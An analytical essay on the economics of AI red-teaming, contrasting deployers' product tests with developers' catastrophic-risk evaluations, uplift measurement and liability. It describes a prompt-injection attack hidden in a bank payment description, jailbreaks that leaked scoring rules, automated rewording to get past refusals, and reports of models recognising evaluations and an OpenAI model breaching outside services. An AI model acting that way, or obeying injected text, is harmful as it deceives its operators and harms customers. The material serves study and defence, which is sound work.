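# Why companies that pay for AI testing rarely test for catastrophic risks

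## What enterprise testing and catastrophic-risk testing each ask

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, so that its owner learns of the faults first. In artificial intelligence, the term covers two different activities. A company that offers an AI product to customers may pay outside specialists to trick the product into leaking data or insulting someone. A company that trains a powerful AI model may bring in biologists and hackers to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Companies that only use AI buy the first kind of test and seldom seem to buy the second. Some people who worry about AI disasters consider this a dangerous gap, while others think these companies are testing what they are responsible for.

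### A bank and its chatbot

A developer is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A deployer is a company that builds a product or an internal tool on a model, usually one that somebody else trained. A company can be both, as OpenAI is when it deploys its own models in ChatGPT. A bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about balances, card disputes and loans is a deployer if it rents a model from a developer, writes standing instructions for it (be polite, talk only about banking), connects it to account records and puts the result in its app. The chatbot is the bank's product, but other companies' products run on the same model.

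Enterprise testing is adversarial testing of a deployed AI product, at the deployer's expense. The bank's tester would look for faults like these:

- Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that it obeys an attacker. A stranger sends a customer a tiny payment, and the payment's description field contains orders to the chatbot.
- Data leakage. A user who claims to be a researcher gets the chatbot to recite the bank's credit-scoring rules.
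- Unauthorised promises. The chatbot tells a customer that the bank will refund a fee, which nobody at the bank agreed to.
- Offensive output. A bored teenager gets the chatbot to insult a religion and posts the screenshot.

The first two examples come from actual tests. Blue41, a security company, found the payment trick while testing a European bank's assistant. The customer asked an ordinary question about recent transactions, the assistant read the attacker's payment description along with the rest, and a fake request to log in again appeared inside the bank's own app. The bank had filters, but the attacker's text looked like ordinary payment data to a filter that read it alone. (Blue41 sells monitoring for such assistants, so it has a reason to publicise the story.)

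The credit-scoring leak comes from *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026). Leal, who works for the outsourcing firm TELUS Digital, set up 24 models from major developers as bank assistants and attacked them with automated prompts. The attacks worked on every model at least some of the time, with success rates from 1 per cent to over 64 per cent. Some models replied that they could not help and then disclosed the information anyway. Leal did not test banks' live chatbots, so a real bank's figure could be better or worse.

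A bank has good reason to pay for enterprise testing, because it is responsible for whatever its assistant tells a borrower. Leal notes that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has held chatbots to the same consumer-protection standards as human agents since 2023. Sellers appeal to such concerns. Prompt Security's *AI red teaming* page lists risks ranging from prompt injection to damage to the customer's brand. Governments are interested in product faults too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise in 2024 to look for biased stereotypes in AI models, and another in 2026 in which more than 80 experts tried to extract data from AI applications.

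### Questions about the model itself

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties or to damage on a national scale, through weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. A tester who works on it asks whether the model the bank rents could enable someone to make a chemical or biological weapon, or carry out a large cyberattack, when they could not have done so otherwise. She also asks whether the model acts against its operators' intentions, which becomes loss of control when they cannot readily stop or correct it.

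Developers act on the answers before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual consequences. If a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. If it lies or does things nobody assigned, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety practices, do some of this work. The head of one nonprofit told NPR that a few dozen such evaluators exist worldwide.

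On weapons and cyberattacks, the quantity of interest is uplift: how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. The comparison does most of the work in that definition. Libraries and search engines already exist, and a model that repeats what they contain has added little danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write uplift as a ratio:

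U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

Suppose 10 in 100 novices complete a stand-in for a harmful task with a search engine, and 50 in 100 complete it with the model. Then U is 5. If only 11 succeed with the model, U is 1.1, even if the transcripts look alarming. If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a separate warning sign, because the model has enabled people to do something they couldn't do before. The ratio doesn't show how common success is, so a rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 also gives a U of 5. Whether that rise matters depends on how many people are trying and what happens when one of them succeeds.

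The choice of baseline can change the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantially more help than internet access alone on tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a first draft of guidelines for developers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would use a stricter baseline, comparing a model with everything the attacker could otherwise use, including other AI models. By that standard, a new model might add almost nothing to what a rival already on the market offers, even though both offer much more help than a search engine.

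Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, the UK's AI safety institute reserves the term for help to people with bad intentions, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also distinguishes "real uplift" in laboratory work from the knowledge-based kind that appears when people draft plans on paper. The evidence so far seems to support this distinction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares two studies: a trial in which 153 novices did not become significantly better at laboratory work with AI, and a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with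 AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

Uplift studies are slow because they need human subjects, so much catastrophic-risk testing consists of capability evaluations. These measure what a model can do when testers try hard to bring the ability out. Testers may give the model tools, let it run code, or ask the developer for a version without its safety training. If the model fails under those conditions, it probably cannot do the task for an amateur either. But a model that succeeds may still be of little use to an amateur, who has to find materials and do the physical work.

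A particular difficulty in testing for loss of control is that the model may recognise the test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies this risk, was more optimistic about current systems. He told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that they do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal, but he doubted that test results are much of a guide to how models behave outside the settings tested.

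### Why a refusal settles so little

Some enterprise tests involve weapons, and these are the easiest to confuse with catastrophic-risk tests. The bank's tester might ask the chatbot for a nerve-agent recipe. This is a content test, which checks whether a product refuses a forbidden request and is scored on the text of its answer. If the chatbot replies that it can discuss only banking, it passes. The bank has learned something it wanted to know, because customers won't be able to post a recipe that appeared under its logo.

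The refusal leaves the uplift question open. It may come from the bank's standing instructions or from a filter in front of the model, and neither applies when someone rents the same model directly. The model might also answer if the user reworded the request. The tester didn't learn whether an answer would have been correct or any better than a textbook.

A failed content test doesn't settle the question either. The chatbot might produce frightening paragraphs that wouldn't help an amateur. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red teaming in general tends to stop once harmful content appears, before anyone checks what a person could do with it or could have done without it.

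Measurements support this separation. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models in the chemical and biological domain on what hazardous knowledge they have, how well they resist a persistent attacker, and how usable their answers are once they give in. The three scores were only loosely correlated across models (about 0.33 to 0.56). Models that resisted well did not give less usable answers when they did give in. For some models, much of the apparent resistance came from filters on the developer's servers that silently dropped requests, rather than from the model's own refusals. The automated grader scored answers about 20 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so the paper uses it to rank models, not to state how dangerous any of them is. There was also no comparison group of people working without AI, so even this study does not measure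 uplift.

A simple count of refusals can also mislead. *RefusalBench* (2026) scored models on biology prompts with Youden's J, a statistic that rises when a model refuses dangerous requests and falls when it refuses legitimate ones. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the comparison, but its J was near zero because it refused legitimate requests almost as often as dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and scored better. A bank might be happy with a chatbot that refuses every question about biology, but those refusals wouldn't show whether the model can tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones.

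The bank's tests are no less useful than capability evaluations, because they cover different failures. A model with no ability in biology can still read out a customer's balance to a thief, and no capability evaluation would catch that.

### How one name came to cover both

The shared name, "red teaming", has a military origin. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled Soviet behaviour. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, using teams that attacked classified systems to find their weaknesses. By the 1990s organisations were hiring outside "tiger teams" to do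 much the same. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) then suggested extending the practice to AI.

AI developers adopted the term "red teaming", and almost at once it came to mean different things. The early red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined include two by Anthropic. For the first version of its model Claude, paid crowdworkers with limited time produced 38,961 attacks, all of which Anthropic published. The workers often returned to the same kind of harm because it was easy to provoke. For Claude 2, Anthropic investigated risks to national security and withheld the specifics as too sensitive. By October 2023, nearly every other kind of AI testing was called red teaming too. That month, a US executive order defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and listed discriminatory outputs and the risks of misuse in the same sentence.

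Feffer and colleagues concluded that the field had no agreed scope for red-teaming, and that offering it as an answer to every risk verged on "security theater". A commercial market for it grew anyway. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists specialist red-teaming organisations among the outsiders a developer might recruit, and vendors now sell automated red-teaming to any company with an AI application. Because the term is so vague, a bank can truthfully report that it has red-teamed its chatbot, and a listener may wrongly assume that the tests covered weapons risks.

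Majumdar and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint. They think AI red teamers focus too much on the model and too little on the system around it, including the people who use it and the decisions that led to building it. Someone who shares that view will not start by assuming that product testing gets too much money.

### Two claims, and a rival reading

The complaint about enterprise testing contains two claims. The descriptive one is that paying deployers mostly do not buy catastrophic-risk tests. Catalogues, surveys and purchase records can support or refute this if tests are classified by what they measure rather than by topic. A bank would be a counterexample if it commissioned an uplift study or a capability evaluation of its rented model, but not if it bought a content test with a few questions about explosives.

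The evaluative claim is that this is a market failure, meaning that the market supplies less testing than would be worth its cost, counting the benefit to everyone it protects. Economists have reasons to expect this, chiefly that most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to the bank and that no court could make the bank pay for all of the harm. But the market has not necessarily failed just because companies rarely test for catastrophic risks. Banks do not commission crash tests of the cars they finance, and nobody calls that a failure, because other people do the testing.

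A rival explanation is that testing the model is properly the developer's job. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of its voluntary guidelines, gives this view official support. It focuses on initial developers because they know most about a model's design and abilities, can reduce risks early for every later application, and control how the model is first released to others. It also warns that the necessary weapons expertise is scarce and often closely guarded, so even developers may lack it, and a retail bank certainly does. If the bank did find that its rented model could help make a pathogen, it could switch suppliers, but it could not repair the model or withdraw it from anyone else. If a hundred banks rented the same model, each would also be paying to repeat the same test.

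I find this persuasive as far as it goes, though "as far as it goes" is where the dispute lies.

The same NIST draft says that applications "may inherit misuse risks from upstream foundation models", and that a deployer's choices about safeguards, setting and use can raise or lower those risks. It advises deployers to start from whatever information the developer shares. Loss-of-control risks are even harder to divide between developer and deployer, because a bank that lets its chatbot move money has created a situation that the developer may never have tested.

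So the division of labour works only if developers test well and share what they find. The evidence that they share it is mixed at best. Developers usually publish a report with each new model, but NPR found that details of how they reached the results can be scant, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, called transparency "quite poor overall right now". The bank can reasonably skip testing for catastrophic risks if the developer has tested for them thoroughly. Otherwise nobody has tested for them properly, and the bank can't easily tell whether that is the case.

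## Economic theory: why a deployer gains little from such a test

Suppose the bank distrusts the developer's testing and considers paying for its own. As a business decision, the purchase makes sense if

(fall in the probability of harm) × (loss the buyer would bear) > (price of the test)

A test does not lower the probability of harm by itself, so the first term means the reduction that follows when somebody acts on the result. The second term covers only the buyer's own losses. The bank bears much of the damage when a chatbot leaks account data, through compensation, fines and departing customers, but it would bear very little of the damage from a catastrophe.

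### Two tests and their worth to a bank

The figures that follow are illustrative. A security firm would charge the bank $50,000 to test its chatbot for prompt injection. The bank thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of a breach costing $10 million, and that fixing what the testers find would cut the chance to 2 per cent. The test is worth 0.03 × $10 million = $300,000 to the bank, six times its price.

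Another firm offers the bank a $500,000 test of whether the model behind the chatbot could help someone build a weapon. Suppose this test, with the precautions that follow from it, would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million. It would then be worth $1 million to society, twice its price. But the bank has only $20 billion to lose. If a court ordered it to pay for the whole disaster, it would go bankrupt after the first $20 billion, and other people would bear the remaining $980 billion. The test is therefore worth at most $20,000 to the bank, a millionth of $20 billion. It is worth that much only if a court would certainly blame the bank rather than the attacker or the developer. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, the value falls to $200.

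Nobody knows whether the one-in-a-million estimate is right. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns against "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe, and that warning applies here. The bank's decision hardly depends on the estimate, though. At a 1 per cent chance of liability, the test would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of disaster by 1 in 400, and no bank has reason to believe a test of its chatbot would do that. The test's value to society depends much more on the estimate. If the true reduction is one in ten million, the test is worth $100,000 to the whole world, which is less than its price, so nobody should buy it.

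The rule also assumes that the bank cares only about averages, when real companies pay extra to avoid ruin. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, adjust the value of an investment for risk with the formula

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely the outcomes scatter) and λ is how much the investor dislikes scatter. Say the test halves the chance of disaster from two in a million to one in a million, and the bank's yearly profits already have a standard deviation of $1 billion. With a 1 per cent chance of liability, the test then reduces the overall standard deviation by about $2,000. If λ is 0.1, that adds $200 to the value of the test. Risk aversion has doubled the bank's valuation, to $400.

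### Harm to strangers

The fall from $20,000 to $200 reflects an externality, a cost borne by people outside a transaction and so not included in its price. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) points out that users harmed by an AI system can take their business elsewhere or demand compensation, while third parties have no such leverage. A customer can close her account if the chatbot reads out her balance to a thief, but the victims of a weapon built with the model's help were probably never customers.

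People sometimes solve externalities by bargaining. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually favours free markets, gives the example of neighbours negotiating with a baker over noise. City-wide air pollution involves too many people for that, so a government has to step in, and global pollution requires governments to agree with each other. The essay argues that AI risk is harder still because people disagree about whether the "pollution" is harmful and when its effects would arrive. A reader's comment restates the point as the Coase theorem, which holds that bargaining can deal with an externality if property rights are strong and transaction costs are low. The bank's potential victims do not know who they are, so they cannot jointly offer it $500,000 for a test.

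Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, argued in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that extinction differs from other large shocks because it destroys all future welfare. He expects existing institutions to underinvest in preventing it, partly because later generations bear the costs. Liability cannot help in the case of extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

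For smaller catastrophes, a legislature or court could move some of the cost back to the bank. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where the law makes people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Porcaro suggests that such a rule might make a model's user jointly liable with the company that hosts it. Courts would have to decide whether "user" includes a bank. But even if the bank's chance of liability rose to 100 per cent, the test would be worth only $20,000 to it.

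### Losses too large to pay

The rest of the shortfall comes from the bank's limited wealth. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986 that someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might do has too little reason to be careful. For the bank, this limit reduces the value of the weapons test from $1 million to $20,000, even assuming that a court would hold it liable.

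Either obstacle alone would prevent the purchase. A bank with unlimited assets but a 1 per cent chance of liability would value the test at $10,000.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies the same reasoning to AI developers. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that cannot pay such sums takes too little care and does not fully compensate its victims. The bank in the example could pay for its $10 million data breach two thousand times over, so it has the right incentive to prevent one. But it could pay only about a sixth of the damage from Katrina and about an eight-hundredth of the cost of the pandemic. Liability therefore works worst for the harms that catastrophic-risk tests are meant to prevent.

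### One test, many users

The bank is only one of the companies that rent the model, and a test could inform them all. Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep non-payers from using it. Friedman thinks tools for controlling AI behaviour have both properties, which makes them hard to profit from. A test result is non-rival but excludable, because a tester can keep it confidential and sell it to one subscriber at a time. But if the result leads the developer to repair the model, every deployer gets the repair, including those that paid nothing.

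A hundred banks like this one might each have a separate one-in-a-million risk that the same test would remove. If courts were certain to hold them liable, the test would be worth $20,000 to each bank and $2 million to all of them together, four times its price. Each could pay $5,000 and be better off. But each would gain more if the other ninety-nine paid, and if they all wait for that, nobody buys the test. *The Economics of Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser, 1996) describes the broader pattern, in which many people acting separately produce a collectively bad outcome, and gives the AIDS epidemic as an example.

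A banking trade association could collect the $5,000 from each member. But at a 1 per cent chance of liability, a hundred banks together value the test at only $20,000, and it would take 2,500 of them to cover the price. So free riding is probably not the main reason deployers don't buy these tests, though it is a real problem.

### When the attacker goes elsewhere

A chatbot that refuses to help an attacker protects the public only if the attacker cannot get the same help from another product. Educated Guesswork, a blog, observes that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which are already powerful enough for many purposes. If 99 out of 100 attackers whom the bank turned away found an equally good substitute, the weapons test would cut the chance of disaster by one in a hundred million, and its value to society would fall from $1 million to $10,000.

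Unlike an externality, this displacement makes the test less valuable to everybody. Where the displacement is strong, there is no reason to regret that the bank didn't pay for the test.

The bank gains when ordinary crime moves elsewhere. A fraudster who gives up on its chatbot and robs a competitor's customers instead no longer costs the bank money. A burglar alarm helps its owner in the same way, by sending thieves next door. The injection test might therefore be worth $300,000 to the bank but rather less to the public, so companies could in principle buy too many tests of this kind.

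Displacement matters less if a model is well ahead of its rivals, because attackers have no equal substitute until the others catch up. It doesn't apply to loss of control, such as the bank's own AI agent moving money against the bank's wishes, because there is no attacker to send elsewhere.

### Tests that the buyer cannot judge

After an injection test, the bank can check what it bought. The testers demonstrate the attack, the bank's engineers fix the chatbot, and the testers try again. A weapons test may well find nothing alarming, and the bank can't tell from that result whether the model is harmless or the tester is incompetent. Catastrophes are too rare for the bank to learn from experience which testers are good.

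A buyer who cannot recognise a good test has no reason to pay more for one, so careful testers may lose business to cheaper ones. George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using used cars as his example. Even a bank that put the public interest ahead of its own finances would face this problem.

Tomei and colleagues see independent audits as a remedy for such gaps in information, but buyers also need to know how good an audit is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception, so that people can compare how thorough audits are. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) adds that insurers also lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk.

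### The case for leaving it to the developer

These reasons explain why the bank doesn't buy the weapons test, but they don't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model, that seems to be the developer. The developer could test the model for $500,000 and can also repair it, while a hundred banks testing separately would spend $50 million to learn the same thing.

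This is the best argument against calling the lack of purchases a market failure, because it implies that the bank *should* value the test at very little.

The argument weakens when the deployer changes the AI system it rents. If the bank retrains the model on its own data, or gives it authority to move money, the bank may be the only company able to test the result cheaply. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3590, that would treat a deployer as a developer if it made a "material and substantial change" that caused harm. Giving the model instructions about card disputes presumably would not count as such a change.

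Calabresi's principle also identifies only who ought to test. The developer still needs a reason to do it.

### The same sum for a developer

Give the developer a worth of $800 billion and a 50 per cent chance of liability. The same test is worth

0.000001 × 0.5 × $800 billion = $400,000

That is 2,000 times its value to the bank, but still less than the $500,000 price.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, has made a similar argument. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes the passage. Ball imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. A lawsuit for that amount would take the company far past insolvency. He calls catastrophic risks "massive negative externalities, often dwarfing the balance sheet of any individual firm", and concludes that companies have little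 incentive to avoid them if doing so is costly now. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* records. In May 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, called for mandatory safety audits, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).)

Baker agrees with the structure of this argument but thinks "little incentive" is too vague. He assumes that an $800 billion company would already be bankrupt after losing $400 billion, since much of its value is goodwill. If the $5 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. He then allows for diminishing returns, with figures that imply each $20 million of safety spending cuts the risk about tenfold. The company would spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. So a company that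 bears 8 per cent of the expected loss does 38 per cent of the ideal spending, because the early dollars achieve the most. By the same arithmetic, about $109 million of expected harm remains. (Baker gives $122 million, which appears to include the company's own spending.)

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the developer's decision on the $500,000 test. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a report that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. At that valuation, the developer could pay for the whole $1 trillion disaster.

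| Most the developer could lose | Chance of liability | Value of the $500,000 test to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion (Baker's adjustment) | 50% | $200,000 |
| $800 billion | 50% | $400,000 |
| $800 billion | 100% | $800,000 |
| $1 trillion (the whole disaster) | 50% | $500,000 |

A deployer can only guess at its chance of being held liable, because the law is unsettled. In Illinois, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill with a safe harbour that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and OpenAI later said that it did not support the safe harbour, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Victims would also need evidence, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that secrecy about testing makes it harder to establish who is liable.

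Testing can create a legal risk for the company that pays for it. DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprinted New York Times editorial, explains that companies are generally liable if they knew or should have known about a danger. A bad test result proves that the company knew. A company that never tested can still be liable if a court decides that it should have tested.

The price of the test also excludes the cost of acting on the result. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the result would delay a release, and the delay would cost $100 million in sales, the expected cost is $5 million, ten times the price of the test. Some of those sales would go to rivals, so the developer loses more from the delay than society does. Friedman describes the resulting race, in which each developer takes less care because it cannot trust the others to be careful. Long-term spending commitments may add to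 the pressure. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable.

Delaying a useful model deprives the public of some benefit. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability for AI partly because it takes more account of benefits that developers do not capture. Those benefits are a reason to be careful about when a test should stop a release, but a weaker reason to skip the test, since the developer could see the result and release the model anyway.

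### Reputation, trust and the wish to survive

A developer whose model contributed to a massacre would lose customers whatever a judge decided, and Tomei and colleagues expect public audits to encourage better practice because a failed audit damages a company's reputation. In the calculation, reputation raises the chance of loss. If it raises the developer's chance from 50 per cent to nearly 100, the test is worth buying. But it cannot raise the maximum loss, because a company's reputation is already part of what the company is worth. The test is therefore still not worth buying for the bank, since even certain ruin would make it worth only $20,000.

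Smaller accidents may give developers a better reason to test. If a test cut the chance of a $10 billion incident by 1 in 5,000, a developer with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay the damages would value the test at $1 million. The developer could afford the damages, so bankruptcy would not limit what it paid. Porcaro describes how an OpenAI model breached at least four outside services during testing in 2026, with fairly benign consequences so far. OpenAI has ordinary commercial reasons to prevent a repeat, and the same work might help prevent something worse. That seems more plausible for cyberattacks and loss of control, where small failures can come first, than for a home-made pathogen.

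Customers' trust is a weaker incentive to test for catastrophic risks. Tomei and colleagues say that uncertainty about AI risk holds back corporate buyers, and that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. So suppliers respond to their customers' worries, but customers worry mostly about their own losses. The bank will pay more for a model that keeps balances private, but has little commercial reason to pay more for one that is useless to terrorists. It could still ask to see the developer's test results. Asking costs almost nothing, and $200 would pay someone to read the results for an hour or two.

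Founders may have a more personal reason to care, since bankruptcy does not limit the loss of someone who dies in the catastrophe. Common Dreams notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. A comment on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* points out that a worker who quits is easy to replace, while a chief executive who fears for his life can redirect the company's money. How much he would spend on testing depends on how far he thinks it would reduce the danger. A founder who would give $10 billion to stay alive would pay only $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death. If he thought testing could lower his chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points, he would pay $10 million.

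A founder who is frightened of AI may still conclude that stopping is useless. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) attributes the same reasoning to all the leading developers. Someone who thinks this way might well pay for tests, which cost little compared with training a model, but be reluctant to delay a release because of the results.

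Staff and investors can also put pressure on companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, urged employees of other AI labs to follow him, and that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to disclose their risks to investors before selling shares to the public. For developers, these pressures together could plausibly outweigh a shortfall of $100,000. They are much weaker for a bank, whose staff and shareholders have little reason to see it as a cause of catastrophes.

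### Predictions

If this reasoning is right, the evidence should show the following:

- Tests sold to deployers mostly cover losses that deployers bear. Weapons appear as content tests, which spare the bank embarrassment.
- After an AI incident, deployers buy protection if the incident threatens their own money or systems. News about weapons risks alone changes their purchases very little.
- Companies use contracts and insurance to limit their exposure to catastrophic losses, and seldom pay for a test in order to reduce them.
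- A moderate fall in price does not bring deployers into the market. At $50,000 the weapons test would still cost 250 times what it is worth to the bank, though a standard test costing a few hundred dollars might sell.
- The exceptions are very large deployers and those that substantially modify a model. A small bank that commissioned an uplift study, with no regulator or customer asking for one, would count against the theory.
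- Developers pay for some catastrophic-risk testing, especially where small failures already cost them money. Governments and philanthropists pay for much of what remains.

The predictions about deployers are the same whether the market has failed or this is a sensible division of labour, because the bank keeps its $500,000 in both cases. The difference is in how developers behave. If the market has failed, they test less thoroughly than the public would want, release models despite bad results, or keep those results to themselves.

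## What testing products and standards contain

The first of these predictions is easy to check, because companies that sell AI tests publish lists of them.

A seller's list of tests is good evidence of what deployers can buy, but weaker evidence of what they want, since adding a test to an automated tool costs the seller little. The list also doesn't show which tests customers run, and it leaves out custom work. A bank that wanted an uplift study, for example, would presumably hire a specialist, and the study wouldn't appear in a catalogue.

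### Counting the tests on one list

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists the tests in a tool that automatically attacks AI products. Each "plugin" tests for one kind of fault, using a model trained to write the attacks. In June 2026 the list had 157 plugins in six categories: 58 on security and access control, 42 on compliance and legal matters, 30 on trust and safety, 14 on brand, 11 ready-made datasets, and 2 that customers fill in themselves.

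Promptfoo's categories are a little untidy. It puts a test for dangerous drug interactions under security, for example, and tests for invented financial data under brand. The table below therefore regroups the plugins. Plugins whose identifiers begin with the name of an industry (financial, medical, telecom and so on) count as industry tests. Tests on mass-casualty weapons have their own row, and all other plugins keep their original category.

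| Subject | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and errors particular to one industry | 52 | Discrimination in mortgage lending |
| Security, data and access | 45 | One customer's data appearing in another's session |
| Offensive, biased or dangerous content | 21 | Insults |
| Crime, copyright and other legal matters | 14 | Agreeing to a contract without supervision |
| Ready-made sets of prompts | 11 | NVIDIA's Aegis dataset |
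| Brand | 10 | Recommending a competitor |
| Mass-casualty weapons | 2 | Chemical and biological weapons |
| The customer's own rules | 2 | A policy that the customer writes |

Two of the 157 tests, about 1 per cent, count as tests for catastrophic risks. Even that count is generous, because one of the two, "indiscriminate weapons", is described only as "Content related to weapons without context". A test on improvised explosives stays in the third row because a home-made bomb would do far less than national-scale damage. Some of the ready-made sets probably also contain weapons questions.

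Promptfoo has twelve tests for telephone companies alone and two for mass-casualty weapons. Telecoms law contains many separate rules that each need their own test, while a single weapons test can generate as many requests as the customer wants, so the counts don't measure how important Promptfoo considers each risk. They show the variety of tests on offer, and most of that variety concerns things that could cost a deployer money.

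The chemical and biological weapons test is one of the compliance tests, listed alphabetically between the tests for misleading phone bills and for the rules on prescribing controlled drugs. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* groups the same test with copyright violations, under "Criminal Activity". (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind chatbots.) Either heading makes sense for a bank, which would see a chatbot that gives out weapons instructions as another legal risk.

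In May 2026, that second page listed no telecom or real-estate tests and nine tests for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). The June list has twelve tests for telecom, eight for real estate and fifteen for coding agents. The weapons tests are the same on both. The additions are what the theory predicts, but they are only weak evidence of where Promptfoo sees demand, because it may not update the two pages together.

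Promptfoo also advises customers testing a foundation model (a general-purpose model with no product built around it) that they can skip the security and access control tests, which make up more than a third of the catalogue. Most of the remaining tests check whether the model's answers are acceptable or accurate. A model developer could therefore use the tool too, but would still need capability evaluations from elsewhere.

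### A weapons test, step by step

The content test described earlier, in which the bank's tester asks for a forbidden recipe, is easy to automate. Promptfoo's *Harmful Content Plugin* describes how its version works. If the bank ran the chemical and biological weapons test on its chatbot, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The bank selects the test and the number of requests. One of Promptfoo's examples, for violent crime, uses 20.
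2. An "unaligned" model writes the forbidden requests. This is a model without the usual training to refuse, since an ordinary model might decline to write them.
3. The tool sends the requests to the chatbot, either plainly or reworded to get around its refusals.
4. The chatbot answers, unless a filter blocks the request first.
5. A grader judges each answer. It considers whether the chatbot recognised the request as harmful, refused to help, showed awareness of the ethics and put the user's safety first.
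6. The tool reports the share of attacks that succeeded.

The fifth step limits what the test can measure because the grader's criteria don't cover whether the answer is correct, whether a novice could follow it, or whether a library book would have been as useful. As a result, a chatbot fails if it confidently invents a recipe for a harmless substance, while one built on a model with expert knowledge of pathogens passes if it politely declines.

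The score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Promptfoo warns customers that success rates vary with the number of attempts, the choice of prompts and the choice of judge, so they shouldn't simply compare figures from different tools. The effect of the number of attempts is easy to calculate. If the chatbot gives in to any one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

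(chance of a clean result after n attempts) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A chatbot that gives in once in 50 attempts has a 67 per cent chance of getting through 20 attempts without a failure, but less than a 2 per cent chance of getting through 200. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is probably too generous, because requests written by the same model tend to be similar and so test less than the same number of different ones.

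### What a pass and a fail each establish

A pass shows only that the bank's chatbot, with its current instructions and filters, refused a particular set of requests. A failure is more conclusive, since one successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed. The bank can then add a filter and repeat the test.

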